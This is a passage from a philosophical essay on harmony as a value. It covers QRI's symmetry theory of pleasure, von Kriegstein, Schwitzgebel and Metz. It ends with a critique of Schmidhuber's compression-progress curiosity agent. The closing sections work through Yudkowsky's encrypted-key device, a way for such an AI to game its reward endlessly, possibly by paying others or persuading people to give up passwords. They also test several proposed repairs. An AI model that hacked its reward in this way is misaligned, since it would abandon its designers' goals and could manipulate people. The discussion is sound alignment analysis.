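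In 2020, Gómez-Emilsson described QRI's own plan to test whether very pleasant states show consonance among Atasoy's patterns, and he hoped the work would soon be finished. He said that success would validate the theory but failure wouldn't invalidate it, because symmetry can appear in many ways. The test could indeed fail because the eighth assumption in the table is false. But if failing a test would barely reduce a theory's credibility, passing it can't add much either, unless everyone expected the theory to fail.

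In the meantime he relies on other people's recordings. Some come from Paul Dennison's 2019 study of brain waves in people in the first two jhanas, blissful states of absorption in Buddhist meditation. Gómez-Emilsson was struck by a clear rhythm at about 5.6 cycles per second and another at 11.23, almost exactly double. He says that most seizures have no such harmonic structure, and that the finding would be very surprising without the symmetry theory. It is less surprising than he suggests, because any regularly repeating wave that isn't a pure sine wave contains components at multiples of its basic frequency. The second rhythm may therefore only reflect the shape of the first. The meditators' bliss is still consistent with the theory, but many other findings would be too.

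He also mentions recordings in which the drug 5-MeO-DMT made activity across the brain more coherent. People who take it often report the best experience of their lives, but some report the worst. He thinks the worst experiences are also highly regular, apart from small flaws that cause intense dissonance. Because the brain would be nearly as orderly in the worst experiences as in the best, a study supporting the theory would have to detect these flaws without asking people how they felt.

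Later work has not filled the gap. Johnson, who has since left QRI, published a shorter account in 2023 that he says proposes better tests but is less ambitious. Closer To Truth's *QRI’s State-Space, Qualia Formalism, Valence Realism* quotes Gómez-Emilsson's 2024 plan to study "cessations", moments in which a meditator's consciousness seems to stop and then return, but reports no results.

### Monotony and enjoyed discords

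Symmetrical things are often dull. An octave is about as consonant as sound can be, but most people would want it to stop if it were repeated for ten minutes. Gómez-Emilsson replies that boredom works against symmetry because the brain, when it is learning nothing new, adds dissonance to make the person move on. The experience then stops being harmonious even though the sound still is. He says that people tire of looking at a cathedral for the same reason.

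The reply is consistent, because the theory is about experiences and not about sounds or buildings. It might also explain why practised meditators can enjoy attending only to their breath, if their training quiets whatever produces boredom. But it weakens the evidence from music. If a consonant sound can produce a dissonant experience, we can learn little about experience from the pleasantness of consonant sounds until someone has measured the experience separately. Researchers could test the theory fairly by playing the octave, asking listeners every minute how much they were enjoying it, and tracking the consonance of their brain activity. If enjoyment collapsed while the consonance stayed high, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

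Discords that people enjoy present the opposite problem. Sometimes the pleasure comes when the discord resolves, and Leibniz thought composers used dissonance this way. The theory can accept such cases because the pleasure still comes from the harmony that follows. Gómez-Emilsson similarly says that the burning of hot sauce, though not itself what people like, raises the energy of the whole experience, which then settles into pleasant waves.

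This fits a Mozart slow movement better than heavily distorted guitars, whose fans may love the grinding sound itself and be disappointed when it stops. Gómez-Emilsson could say that a fan's brain is consonant even though the guitars are not. That may be true, but he would then be saying that a harmonious sound makes the brain dissonant when it is monotonous, while the guitars' dissonant sound makes it consonant. Both could happen, but without measurements we can tell which is happening only by whether the listener is enjoying the music.

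### Which symmetry?

Even a perfect brain scan wouldn't settle the matter, because it isn't clear which features should count when measuring its symmetry. An empty chessboard has eight symmetries if one ignores the colours of the squares. If the colours count, it has four, since a quarter turn puts black squares where white ones were. With the pieces set out for a game, its only symmetry is the one that leaves everything in place. How symmetrical the board is therefore depends on which features count. Nozick faced the same problem with his gramophone record.

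QRI recognises that the theory would be ill-defined if the choice of mathematical object were arbitrary, because different objects could describe the same experience. It replies that a finished science of consciousness may leave only one natural choice, and that until then one can prefer objects that need the least translation from the physical facts. It adds that plausible candidates are unlikely to differ much in symmetry. It is reasonable to hope that a finished science will leave one natural choice, but the claim about symmetry needs an argument, since colouring in half the squares of a chessboard halves the number of its symmetries.

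Unpleasant experiences are even less well defined. *A review of Principia Qualia* quotes Johnson's suggestion that pain is a kind of antisymmetry, while plain asymmetry is neutral. He chose not to develop the idea because he worried that people might use a formal account of suffering to do harm. His caution is understandable, but it means the theory does little to explain why a toothache is bad. Someone with a severe toothache thinks only about the pain, so her state might look rather harmonious by a crude measure such as compressibility.

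The reviewer, who is sympathetic to some of the book, objects that Johnson jumps from physics to feeling without explaining the levels in between. If physical symmetry were a good guide to pleasure, a uniform rock would be happy. A defender can say that the theory doesn't apply to rocks because they have no experiences, but this doesn't answer the objection about the missing levels. Johnson answers that symmetry often appears at several scales at once, so it may connect the lowest level to the highest. A salt crystal, for example, is symmetrical at several scales. But a heap of salt is not symmetrical even though each grain is, so we can't assume that the connection holds in a brain.

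Others doubt that pleasure is identical to symmetry. A reader of Johnson's extract suggested that symmetry might merely trigger pleasure in many cases, and gave the example of rage, which can be euphoric when people give in to it. Gómez-Emilsson makes nearly the same objection to rival theories. For instance, a theory on which the brain likes efficient computation explains when pleasure occurs but not what the liking consists in. He thinks only the symmetry theory explains that. Yet one can also ask why a symmetrical object should feel like anything, let alone feel good. Johnson may reply that explanation has to stop somewhere, and that nobody asks why water should be H₂O. But chemists accept that water is H₂O because this explains how it freezes, boils and reacts with other things, and the symmetry theory has not yet explained anything that precisely.

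### What pleasure is and what makes it good

Suppose these doubts are mistaken, every prediction has come true by 2050, and pleasantness is identical to the symmetry of an experience. One might then conclude that harmony is good in itself, since pleasure is good and pleasure is a harmony.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Heat in a gas is the motion of its molecules, and heat warms your hands, but the motion of a passing train doesn't. Similarly, the kind of symmetry that is a pleasant experience might be good, while the symmetry of a crystal or an unheard quartet is worth nothing. A hedonist could accept the whole theory and still hold this view.

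Someone who values harmony could also accept the theory, and add that pleasure is good because harmony is good wherever it occurs. This view would be more unified than Nozick's, which had to treat pleasure as a separate value. But the theory gives no reason to think that harmony is good where there is no pleasure. To defend that claim, one has to look at cases such as Moore's empty world, and discoveries about brains don't bear on those. Someone else might hold that pleasure and harmony in art are two separate goods, and a preference theorist might hold that pleasure benefits people only because they want it. The theory is compatible with all of these positions. Johnson himself says he has moved away from hedonistic utilitarianism as a practical ethics and now believes in virtue ethics.

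Suppose researchers found that agony was the most symmetrical experience and mild pleasure one of the least. Almost everyone would conclude that the symmetry theory was false, rather than that agony was in some way good. This suggests that people value pleasant experiences for being pleasant, and would value their symmetry only if they learned that symmetry and pleasantness are the same thing.

A defender of harmony can object that the imagined discovery is impossible if the theory is true, and that reactions to impossible cases prove little. She can add that people once judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the feeling of warmth, and now trust the thermometer over the feeling. A well-tested measure of symmetry might likewise correct people's reports about how much they enjoyed a holiday. But even if it showed how pleasant the holiday was, it wouldn't show that the pleasantness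 mattered because the experience was symmetrical.

The theory's harmony also differs somewhat from the harmony philosophers have admired. Hutcheson and Whitehead wanted variety held together, whereas Gómez-Emilsson expects the most pleasant states to contain almost no information, like the boundless, featureless space that some meditators describe. *A review of Principia Qualia* raises this as a worry, because interesting experiences seem to need complexity. It also quotes Johnson's observation that, on the leading mathematical theory of consciousness, maximizing symmetry makes consciousness fall away very quickly. If so, the most harmonious mind would be barely conscious. Whitehead would have called it trivial, and a hedonist would have to ask whether it still had enough experience for its bliss to count for much.

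## Harmony with the world: von Kriegstein and Schwitzgebel

The philosophers Hasko von Kriegstein and Eric Schwitzgebel look for harmony in the fit between a person and the world. A meditator in featureless bliss may have a perfectly harmonious mind but lack this fit, for example by failing to notice that the room is on fire. In *Well-Being as Harmony* (2020), von Kriegstein uses this fit to explain how well a life goes for the person living it. Schwitzgebel wants it to explain much more, and he has been sketching an ethics of harmony on his blog since 2024.

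### Three ways of fitting the world

Von Kriegstein takes Nozick's experience machine to suggest that mental states often get their value from how they relate to the world, and he describes three relations that are good for a person.

1. Correspondence: a mental state that aims to match the world does match it, and not by accident.
2. Positive orientation: the person likes, wants or approves of something that is actually the case.
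3. Fitting response: the person has the attitude that something merits, such as admiration for courage or hatred of cruelty.

Knowledge and achievement count as correspondence. When a hiker knows that a bridge has collapsed, her belief matches the river, and if she builds a new bridge, she makes the river match her plan. A man whose wild guesses all happened to be right would correspond to the world without being in harmony with it. Pleasure and life satisfaction count as positive orientation, because von Kriegstein thinks pleasure is itself a satisfied attitude of this kind. Moral virtue counts as fitting response, since it consists largely in loving good and hating evil. The best friendships involve all three relations.

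Positive orientation seems to count too many things as good for a person. In Parfit's example, he meets a stranger and hopes she will recover from an illness, but her recovery would hardly improve his life if he never heard of it. Von Kriegstein answers that satisfied attitudes differ in weight. If someone believes that what she wanted has happened, the weight depends on how much she enjoys it. If she doesn't believe it has happened, the weight depends on how committed she was to bringing it about. So a football fan gains from a victory only as much as he enjoys it, while a player also gains from having worked for it.

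Von Kriegstein derives seven familiar goods from three principles, which gives objective list theorists an answer to the complaint that their lists are arbitrary. He doesn't try to reduce the three principles to one. He describes the theory as the attractive core of Nozick's claim that all value is organic unity. Nozick never explained which relations unify things. Von Kriegstein names three that connect a mind with the world, and he claims only that they are good for the person.

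It is less clear why all three deserve the name "harmony". A. C. Ewing thought harmony was the most promising candidate if there were only one good, but he rejected it because heroic struggle is good but not harmonious. Von Kriegstein can count the struggle as a fitting response to what the hero fights. But Ivan Karamazov, who refuses to join the final chorus, may then be in harmony with the world because he responds to a child's torture as it deserves. Those who join the chorus are also in harmony with the world, because they approve of how things are, and it seems odd to use a musical term for both responses.

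Beauty doesn't have a secure place in the theory either. Ruth admired the real valley, while Walter stood beside her and enjoyed only the sun. If there are objective standards of beauty, their responses differ in how fitting they are. Von Kriegstein is inclined to think there are no such standards, though he isn't confident and would accept the consequences either way. If he is right, Ruth's admiration is good for her in the same way as Walter's pleasure in the warmth. An engineer who thoroughly understands a sewage system and likes how it works could be as much in harmony with the world as Ruth is.

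### Delight in cruelty

Von Kriegstein tests his theory on two cases. Don wants his neighbours to suffer, and Nigel enjoys thinking about the misery of starving children. Von Kriegstein accepts that Don benefits in one respect if he gets what he wants, but adds that this gives nobody a reason to help him get it. But both men respond to suffering in a way it doesn't merit, which is bad for them even if they never notice. Von Kriegstein therefore thinks anger at wrongdoers should usually include a little pity.

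A hedonist will accept the first half of this verdict and reject the second. Suppose Don has a kind neighbour who takes as much pleasure in other people's recoveries as Don takes in their illnesses. The hedonist thinks the two men gain equally, while von Kriegstein thinks the neighbour gains more. People who pity Don may simply be glad they aren't like him, and von Kriegstein admits that he could be suspected of confusing a morally better life with one that is better for the person. He replies only that fitting attitudes are one part of well-being among others.

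Correspondence makes the case harder. Suppose Don either hears by chance that his neighbour has lost everything, or spends a year skilfully bringing about that loss.

| What it does for Don | He hears of it by chance | He brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1 | 1 |
| Achievement | 0 | 3 |
| Enjoyment | 4 | 4 |
| Unfitting attitude | −6 | −6 |
| Total | −1 | 2 |

On von Kriegstein's account, Don does better by ruining his neighbour than by gloating over an accident. Von Kriegstein could avoid this by making the penalty larger when a cruel attitude leads to action, but he gives no rule for setting the penalty because he leaves the theory of what makes lives go badly for another occasion. He concedes that someone without scruples can sometimes gain more than he loses. That may well be true of some villains, but if so, harmony with the world is no more a guarantee against cruelty than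 organic unity was.

### The distant planet

Schwitzgebel asks what makes things good in general. In *Harmonizing with the Dao* (2025), he imagines a planet on the far side of the galaxy, hidden behind the galactic core, with which nobody on Earth will ever interact. He asks what one would hope the planet is like, for that planet's sake. He thinks most people would hope for a planet rich in life rather than sterile rock, with beings capable of love, art, science, sport and philosophical wonder as well as microbes and jungle.

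The example removes the interests of people on Earth, as Moore tried to do with his two worlds. But Moore's worlds had nobody in them, while Schwitzgebel's planet is full of creatures who enjoy themselves, so a hedonist would hope for it too. To test hedonism, one would have to compare this planet with one that has the same total pleasure but only a single kind of animal, dozing contentedly. Many people would still hope for the livelier planet, although this may be because it is more interesting to imagine. Schwitzgebel also thinks even the existence of stones has some value, but a preference for life over bare rock can't show that.

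Schwitzgebel uses "the Dao" to mean the world as processes and patterns, including the rise of mountains, the growth of fingernails and the way strangers greet each other. In *The Ethics of Harmonizing with the Dao*, he combines the ideas of two ancient Chinese thinkers. The Confucian Xunzi thought people should fit in with Heaven and Earth by developing good customs, such as sowing in the right season and giving each person a proper role. Schwitzgebel finds this too conformist and draws on the Daoist Zhuangzi, who delighted in huge useless trees and people with missing feet, to correct it. In *Diversity, Disability, Death, and the Dao* (2025), he sums up the resulting ideal as participating harmoniously in "the awesome flourishing of things".

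Schwitzgebel's ideal is closer to an aesthetic one than von Kriegstein's. He says that melody and harmony together create a beauty that neither has alone, and he doubts that there is a sharp line between aesthetic and ethical value. His insistence on difference also resembles the idea of unity in variety. But most of his examples of taking part in harmony have little to do with beauty. A custodian who keeps a campus clean and smiles at a tired student is contributing to something good, and one could praise him for that without mentioning music.

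### The bulldozer and the footpath

In *Four Aspects of Harmony* (2025), Schwitzgebel adopts von Kriegstein's three relations but objects to his account of achievement. In music, he says, the harmony follows the melody and adds something different. When someone learns that the sun is setting, the mind follows the world. When someone bulldozes a hill to match a blueprint, however, the hill has to follow the plan, and the bulldozer would flatten any other hill in the same way. The result is an achievement that corresponds to the plan, but Schwitzgebel denies that the builder has harmonised with the hill. A footpath that traces the hill's curves, skirts a stream and follows a line of oaks would be a harmonious achievement.

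Here the harmony does seem to be aesthetic. Suppose a straight path and a winding one on the hill would be equally useful, pleasant to walk on and harmless to the oaks. Someone who still thought the winding path better could point to how its line fits the hill's. Hutcheson and Moore had this kind of fit in mind, and a hedonist would have to say that it has no value beyond the pleasure of seeing it.

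Other achievements fit the model badly. The people who eradicated smallpox didn't accommodate the virus; they wiped it out. Schwitzgebel could say that they were in harmony with human life, as he says that felling a tree can be when the timber goes into a beautiful home. But then someone who flattens a hill to build a hospital is in harmony with human life as well. To sustain the complaint about the bulldozer, we need a reason to think that people should harmonize with the hill and not with the hospital.

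Thomas Jahnke, a reader of the post, pointed out that different voices in a piece can lead at different times. Another reader, Stefan Kac, raised counterpoint, in which independent lines produce harmony without one having to follow another. The woman listening to her string quartet might hear this. Schwitzgebel already allows that the follower can change the leader and that people are sometimes the melody, so he could accept the point. But if neither side has to lead, shaping the world to one's plans is no longer unharmonious merely because the plan came first.

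A smaller problem is that his account of music fits knowledge poorly. He says that harmony must not duplicate what it accompanies, yet a true belief seems good because it gets things right without adding anything. He can reply that a belief about a sunset is so different from the sunset that it doesn't duplicate it. But the time of the last train and someone's knowledge of it don't seem to enrich each other.

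Schwitzgebel also wants to widen fitting response. He thinks von Kriegstein's examples, such as admiring the beautiful, make it look too much like correspondence. He adds bodily examples, including catching something a friend throws, merging smoothly into traffic, and swinging round with a dance partner. The fourth form of harmony, which he calls new resonances, covers things that neither match the world nor respond to it in any obvious way. A daydream about a dead friend, a joke at dinner, or a pair of sparkly earrings can enrich the world by building on what is already there.

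New resonances account for the artist's originality, whereas the first three forms describe the artist mainly as an admirer or a skilled worker. They are also the hardest form to recognise, since a new building in an old street may shock everyone for twenty years and then seem to belong there. Schwitzgebel says that what is new should build on the old without clashing, but in a Zhuangzian spirit he also approves of breaking traditions for the better. He gives no way to tell a fruitful clash from an ordinary one.

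### Must the pattern already be good?

Schwitzgebel's ideal is to harmonise with *flourishing* patterns, so he doesn't have to praise a railway clerk who draws up efficient timetables for trains to a concentration camp, even though the clerk fits in well with the process around him. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that this depends on a prior view of what flourishing is. The example of the distant planet also shows that flourishing comes before harmony, since the planet is supposed to be better for having art and love even though nobody on Earth can take part in its life.

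So harmonising with a pattern can't be what makes the pattern good. When a reader asked whether the other values could conflict with harmony or were forms of it, Schwitzgebel called the question interesting and said he had no full framework yet and might never have one.

Schwitzgebel may not need harmony to be the source of all value. He could hold that love and art are good, and that taking part in them is a further good. Moore's principle of organic wholes would allow this, and von Kriegstein's fitting response works the same way. But cruelty raises a problem for the further good. Schwitzgebel says that someone who thrills at the suffering of kittens is in harmony with their suffering and out of harmony with their well-being. If harmony always counts for something, the thrill is good in one respect. If harmony counts only when its object is good, then fit alone is not enough to add value.

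Another option is to stop selecting among patterns. Some Daoists have held that everything in the Dao is equally good, in which case one can't choose the wrong pattern. The third-century commentator Guo Xiang partly accepted this view. Dockstader (2026), in *Guo Xiang's value monism*, reads him as holding that there is only one basic value and that every other value is somehow also that value. Schwitzgebel prefers several basic values and thinks that things can go better or worse. This lets him condemn the railway clerk, but only by appealing to values other than harmony.

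### Which harmony wins

Patterns often conflict, as when a man's wife wants one thing and his mother another. Schwitzgebel suggests considering how sharp each clash would be and which relationship is more worth sustaining, and he thinks no formula will settle every case. An anonymous reader asked how anyone could measure and compare amounts of harmony. *Development and Validation of the Unified Harmony Measure* (2026) describes a scale developed by psychologists, but it treats harmony as something that supports well-being and sustainability, so it wouldn't help anyone decide whether a path suits a hill better than a road does.

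The same reader raised a dilemma about scale. If harmony in a larger system always outranks harmony in a smaller one, society's harmony outranks the family's, and the harmony of the cosmos outranks both. Cosmic harmony would then seem to be the single highest good, but Schwitzgebel denies that there is one. If larger harmonies don't take priority, people seem free to favour whichever harmony they like.

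Schwitzgebel replied that he doesn't mind a little relativism and sees no reason why the larger system must take priority. He thinks it might be worth clashing with society to avoid a serious break with one's family, because society will probably carry on well enough and the family won't.

This is sensible when the clash is over an unpopular marriage. But an official who gives a public job to his cousin could say the same thing. The state will survive one bad appointment, and his family might never forgive a refusal. One could answer that a state would not carry on well if every official reasoned this way. That answer seems right, but it appeals to the effects of a general practice, while Schwitzgebel considered only the effects of one person's clash in his reply.

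### Taking part or maximising

Consequentialism holds that the rightness of actions depends on their consequences, and its simplest version tells people to produce as much good as they can. Schwitzgebel denies that there is any single good, or any bundle of goods, that people should maximise, partly because he believes in many basic values and doubts that they yield a definite ranking of everything one might do. This reason isn't enough by itself to reject maximising, since Moore also believed in several goods and still told people to produce as much as possible of the whole bundle. And even without a complete ranking, people can avoid an option that is clearly worse than another.

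Part of Schwitzgebel's reason is that participating in something good doesn't need a further objective. Suppose Maria sings in a village choir every Thursday, and learns that three other villages could have choirs if she spent those evenings raising money instead. Someone who wants to maximize harmony should tell her to stop singing. Schwitzgebel can say that singing and raising money are both good ways of participating, and that she may do either. Similarly, he says that a person improvising music alone at home needn't systematically weigh it against fighting world hunger.

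The philosopher Matthew Hammerton objected, in a comment on the January post, that if taking part is good, more of it must be better, so the ideal ought to tell people to take part as much as they can. He also asked what someone should do if holding back now would let her take part much more later, or give other people greater opportunities. Schwitzgebel answered that he reads Daoism as permissive. He could play the piano, visit his parents-in-law, write to his son or research effective charities, and all of these would be good. Some might be better than others, but a Daoist would reject a policy of always comparing the options and choosing the best.

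The reply works in ordinary situations, and most people who aren't consequentialists would accept something like it. It doesn't settle Hammerton's two cases, and it needs a limit. If the pianist hears a neighbour calling for help, the value of playing doesn't justify ignoring the call. Schwitzgebel could say that ignoring it would be a harsh discord. But the call matters because of what will happen to the neighbour, and it would matter just as much if the pianist couldn't perceive the discord. Schwitzgebel himself thinks that failing to urge effective social action is arguably a weakness of Daoism.

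### Metz against maximising machines

Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher in South Africa, holds a similar view about maximising. In *African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility*, a chapter in Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), he gives four reasons against programming automated systems to produce the greatest balance of well-being. He draws these reasons from values common in sub-Saharan Africa. He treats the machines as tools, so his argument is about what their designers should do.

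| Reason | Example | What maximising could require | What Metz thinks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | A self-driving car can get two dying passengers to hospital only by running down a pedestrian | Run the pedestrian down | Spare the pedestrian |
| Group rights | Foreign powers enslave a small people to mine minerals for far larger populations | A weapons system helps the enslavers | It helps the enslaved resist |
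| Family first | A home robot can save either an old, sick mother or a young, healthy visitor | Save the visitor | Save the mother |
| Self-sacrifice | An officer wants a weapons system to put two soldiers' lives before his own, though slightly more well-being would result if he survived | Overrule him | Let him choose |

A defender of maximising might reply that people would be afraid to walk anywhere if cars ran pedestrians down to save passengers. Metz considers a similar reply about a sheriff who frames an innocent man, and answers it by supposing that nobody finds out. That assumption is fair in a thought experiment about one sheriff, but a carmaker chooses a rule for many cars and could hardly keep it secret. The example of the mother is harder for the defender to explain away, because many people would think the robot should save her even if everyone knew the rule.

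Harmony is central to Metz's wider theory, though it isn't a premise in any of these arguments. The theory draws on *ubuntu*, a southern African word for the humanity people realise through their relations with others. According to a summary of one of his talks in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Metz explains the duty to save one's mother by the long communal tie with her. Woodard explains in *Metz on the Common Good and the Relational Theory* that people with such a tie think of themselves as a "we", enjoy belonging together, and try to understand one another and help one another live better, out of sympathy.

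Metz's conception of harmony is very different from aesthetic harmony. Players who detest each other can perform a Haydn quartet beautifully, and a loving family can sing badly out of tune. Metz wouldn't count a smoothly running caste society as harmonious unless its members cared about one another. He gets the right answer because his definition of harmony includes concern for people.

Metz adds in a note that his objections also apply to maximising objective goods of the kind Moore believed in, at least when it doesn't matter whose goods they are. So a car that maximised harmony instead of pleasure would be no safer. It might be more dangerous, since maximising harmonious relationships would add a reason to run down a recluse to save two passengers with large families.

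Metz once came close to recommending this kind of maximising. Oyowe quotes an early principle of Metz's that an action is right just insofar as it "produces harmony and reduces discord", and Farland (2007), in *'African Intuitions' and Moral Theory*, took him to mean that people should always promote harmony in the community. Because promoting friendly relationships might sometimes justify violating someone's rights, Metz added a constraint. In his later theory, each person's *capacity* for communal relationships has the highest value, and people have a duty to honour that capacity rather than produce as many such relationships as possible. On this theory, the car must spare the recluse because he has the capacity too.

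Woodard doubts that the capacity can play this role. Capacities are usually valuable because of what people do with them, and people can use this one to keep up a relationship that makes everyone in it miserable. Metz would presumably say that honouring the capacity doesn't mean supporting that use of it. But the obvious explanation for this is that the relationship is bad, and then the value of relationships seems more basic than the value of the capacity.

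Woodard suggests a way to keep the idea of taking part while still judging practices by their consequences. In many communities people are expected to greet their elders. For Woodard, a young man's reason to greet an old woman is that this is how people there take part in respecting one another, and he doesn't have to calculate whether the greeting will do any good. The practice is worth having because people live better with it, and if it made them worse off, they would have reason to change it or give it up. Maria could think about her choir in the same way, and so could a hedonist, if living better means having more pleasure.

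## Schmidhuber's agent rewarded for finding patterns

Metz warns about machines that maximise well-being. The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked since 1990 on agents rewarded for finding patterns, which is closer to what artists and scientists do. His theory defines beauty and gives an exact rule for when the agent receives a reward, so one can work out how such an agent would behave.

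### Beauty in bits

A computer needs far less memory for a picture of a chessboard than for a picture of television static, because it can store a rule for the squares instead of a value for every dot. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, uses this fact to define beauty. If *L*(*D*, *O*, *t*) is the number of bits that an observer *O* needs at time *t* to encode some data *D*, the beauty of the data to that observer is

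*B*(*D*, *O*, *t*) = −*L*(*D*, *O*, *t*).

The fewer bits the observer needs, the more beautiful the data. How many bits that is depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who has seen many faces can store a new one as a standard face plus some deviations, so a face close to the standard takes fewer bits. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, thinks this explains why many people prefer faces like their own, which they see in the mirror every day. (That paper leaves out the minus sign, but its examples only make sense with it.)

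Interestingness is the rate at which beauty grows, or equivalently the rate at which the number of bits falls:

*I*(*D*, *O*, *t*) = ∂*B*/∂*t* = −∂*L*/∂*t*.

Suppose a woman hears a recording of "Frère Jacques" sung as a round by four voices. Suppose also that it takes 1,000 bits to encode the tune and 20 bits to encode "the same tune again, starting later".

| Stage | Bits needed | Beauty | Reward |
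|---|---|---|---|
| She hears four separate tunes | 4,000 | −4,000 | none yet |
| She notices that the second voice copies the first | 3,020 | −3,020 | 980 |
| She notices that all four voices sing the same tune | 1,060 | −1,060 | 1,960 |
| She plays the recording again | 1,060 | −1,060 | 0 |

The reward is for discovery, not beauty. In the last row, she finds the round as beautiful as she ever has, but she gets no reward. Her rewards add up to 2,940, the number of bits she needed at first minus the number she needed in the end. A choirmaster who recognised the round at once would need only 1,060 bits from the start, so he would find it just as beautiful but get no reward. The most rewarding thing is therefore one that looks completely disordered at first and turns out to be very simple.

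The definition of beauty keeps only the half of Hutcheson's rule that concerns uniformity. If two things are equally varied, the more uniform one will usually take fewer bits to describe, but the formula gives no credit for variety. A single note held for an hour takes fewer bits than the round. To avoid having to call the note more beautiful, Schmidhuber compares only patterns that the observer classes as comparable. His scores always depend on an observer, whereas Birkhoff gave each polygon one score for everybody. Moore's unseen mountains therefore have no particular degree of beauty until someone specifies whose knowledge to measure them by.

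A hedonist can accept all this as psychology, though some people will doubt even the psychology. A blogger covering one of Schmidhuber's talks live for The New Atlantis (2009) asked where the compression was in Jackson Pollock's *Autumn Rhythm*. The blogger argued that even if simple fractal equations underlie the drips, people admire the painting and not the equations. Schmidhuber can answer that viewers may compress what they see without knowing it, and feel the progress without being able to say what they have learned. That is possible, but then we can't check the theory by asking people what patterns they found.

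### How the agent earns its reward

Schmidhuber's agent has four parts. A compressor stores everything the agent has done and observed in as few bits as it can, and a learning algorithm keeps improving the compressor. A third part measures each improvement and turns it into a reward, and a controller chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most reward. If *C*(*p*, *h*) is the number of bits that compressor *p* needs for history *h*, the reward for an improvement from *p*(old) to *p*(new) is

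*r* = *C*(*p*(old), *h*) − *C*(*p*(new), *h*).

Both compressors have to encode the same history, including the latest observations. Otherwise the agent would lose reward by seeing something new, because a longer history usually takes more bits. If it has no other goals, the agent chooses the actions that maximise the expected sum of these rewards over the rest of its life.

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, got rewards for prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that an agent will improve most where it predicts worst. But such an agent can watch television static for ever, because it will always predict static badly. The following year he began rewarding *improvement* in prediction instead. The agent then gets no reward for watching static, because watching it doesn't make it more predictable, and soon gets none for sitting in a dark room. In Schmidhuber's example, a room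 is full of red boxes, which each contain a new pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes, which contain noise. The agent only has to learn to open the next red box.

In most of this work, the reward for finding patterns supplements external rewards, such as one for reaching a place the agent's designers chose, and the two kinds of reward can be added together. Schmidhuber argues that curiosity helps an agent when external rewards are rare, because the skills it learns by exploring may be useful later. He concedes that curiosity can also do harm, but assumes the environment is benign enough that this doesn't matter much.

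### The device with the hidden key

In October 2009, Schmidhuber presented the theory at the Singularity Summit, a conference about advanced AI. According to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in his Stanford talk *The AI Alignment Problem*, Schmidhuber proposed increasing the compression of environmental data as the only goal a general AI would need. Such an AI would do science, because understanding the world lets one describe it more briefly, and it would make art for a similar reason.

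Yudkowsky told the story to criticise Schmidhuber, and may have exaggerated it. The New Atlantis's live blog describes a talk about how curiosity, art and humour work, with examples such as an artist who could supposedly draw Barack Obama's face in five lines. It mentions no proposal about what an AI should value. If Schmidhuber did recommend compression as an AI's only goal, he went further than in his papers.

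Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the AI could score much higher by building a certain device than by doing science or art. The device would encrypt a regular stream of data with a secret key, show the AI the result, and then reveal the key.

Suppose the device takes a million 1s and encrypts them with a key of 256 bits. The result looks like noise to the AI, which needs about 1,000,000 bits to store it. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, far too many to try. Then the device displays the key. If the AI already knows how the cipher works, it can now replace the whole stream with an instruction to encrypt a million 1s with this key. That takes 256 bits for the key and perhaps 100 for the rest, so the AI saves more than 999,600 bits. The device then chooses a new key and starts again.

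Schmidhuber estimates that a brain could store a lifetime of sensation at roughly 100,000 bits a second. At that rate, each round takes ten seconds, so the AI could complete 8,640 rounds a day, and the last would be worth as much as the first.

No amount of science or art could earn the AI noticeably more reward than the device does. As the round showed, the total reward from any data is the number of bits they take at first minus the number they take in the end. If the AI never uses more bits than the raw data contain, it can earn at most one bit of reward for each bit that reaches its senses, and the device already delivers over 99.96% of that maximum. To match the device, a physicist who discovered a law as good as Newton's would have to explain nearly everything she saw and have understood none of it beforehand.

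The device also gets past Schmidhuber's 1991 fix, under which static earns no reward because it contains no pattern. The encrypted stream contains a pattern that the AI doesn't yet know and can learn in an instant, so it meets both of his conditions. The AI can therefore give itself an endless supply of new patterns to find.

### Can the formula be repaired?

The most natural repair is to give no reward for patterns that the agent planted itself. This stops the simplest version of the device, but the agent could pay someone else to run it, or collect other people's encrypted files and persuade them to hand over their passwords. The rule would also take away the artist's reward. Schmidhuber says he found it extremely rewarding to discover, after hundreds of failed attempts, the simple geometry that let him construct one of his own drawings, but he had put that pattern there himself. Asking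 whether the maker knew the pattern in advance doesn't separate the artist from the device, because the AI doesn't know the key in advance either.

Another repair is to reward only patterns that help compress *later* observations. The agent would still be rewarded for finding Newton's law, which shortens the description of apples that haven't fallen yet, but not for learning an old key, which is no use once the device has chosen a new one. However, the device could keep using each key for a while after revealing it. The agent's new compressor would then do far better than its old one on data the agent had not yet seen, and the agent would be rewarded again. The rule would also undervalue a pattern that occurs in only one string quartet.

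Counting computation time changes the reward very little. In one version of Schmidhuber's measure, halving the running time is worth one bit, so if decrypting the stream takes a hundred times as many steps as printing it from memory, the agent loses about 6.6 bits out of nearly a million. Discounting later rewards, which Schmidhuber advises against, would make the problem worse, because the device produces a reward every ten seconds and a research programme may take ten years to produce one.

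A more thorough repair is to subtract from the agent's reward every bit that it has to store when new data arrive. The encrypted stream then lowers the reward by a million bits, and revealing the key restores only most of them, so the agent loses a little reward on every round. This blocks the example, but the agent's total reward now depends only on how few bits its whole history takes in the end. The best history is one in which almost nothing happens, so the agent would go into a dark room and stay there. Schmidhuber makes this objection to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory describes agents that act to make their experience predictable. Schmidhuber's own agent leaves the dark room because storing new data doesn't reduce its reward, and for the same reason it accepts a million bits of apparent noise.

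Adding external rewards is closer to what Schmidhuber does in his papers. An AI that was also rewarded for curing diseases might spend some of its time on medicine. He expects the reward for curiosity to fade once an agent has learned what there is to learn, so that its other goals take over. But with the device, there is always something left to learn, so the designers would have to cap the reward for curiosity or make it very small. They would then rely on the other goals to make the AI behave well.

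Schmidhuber might also say that no real agent would behave like this, because people would find the device very dull. People surely would, and someone who receives an encrypted disk full of blank files, and then the password, doesn't feel she has made a great discovery. But this may be because she never takes in the encrypted bits and can't run the cipher in her head, so the password saves her brain no bits. A computer can take in the bits and run the cipher, so if it also found the device dull, its reward would have to measure something other than the number of bits saved.

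### What the example counts against

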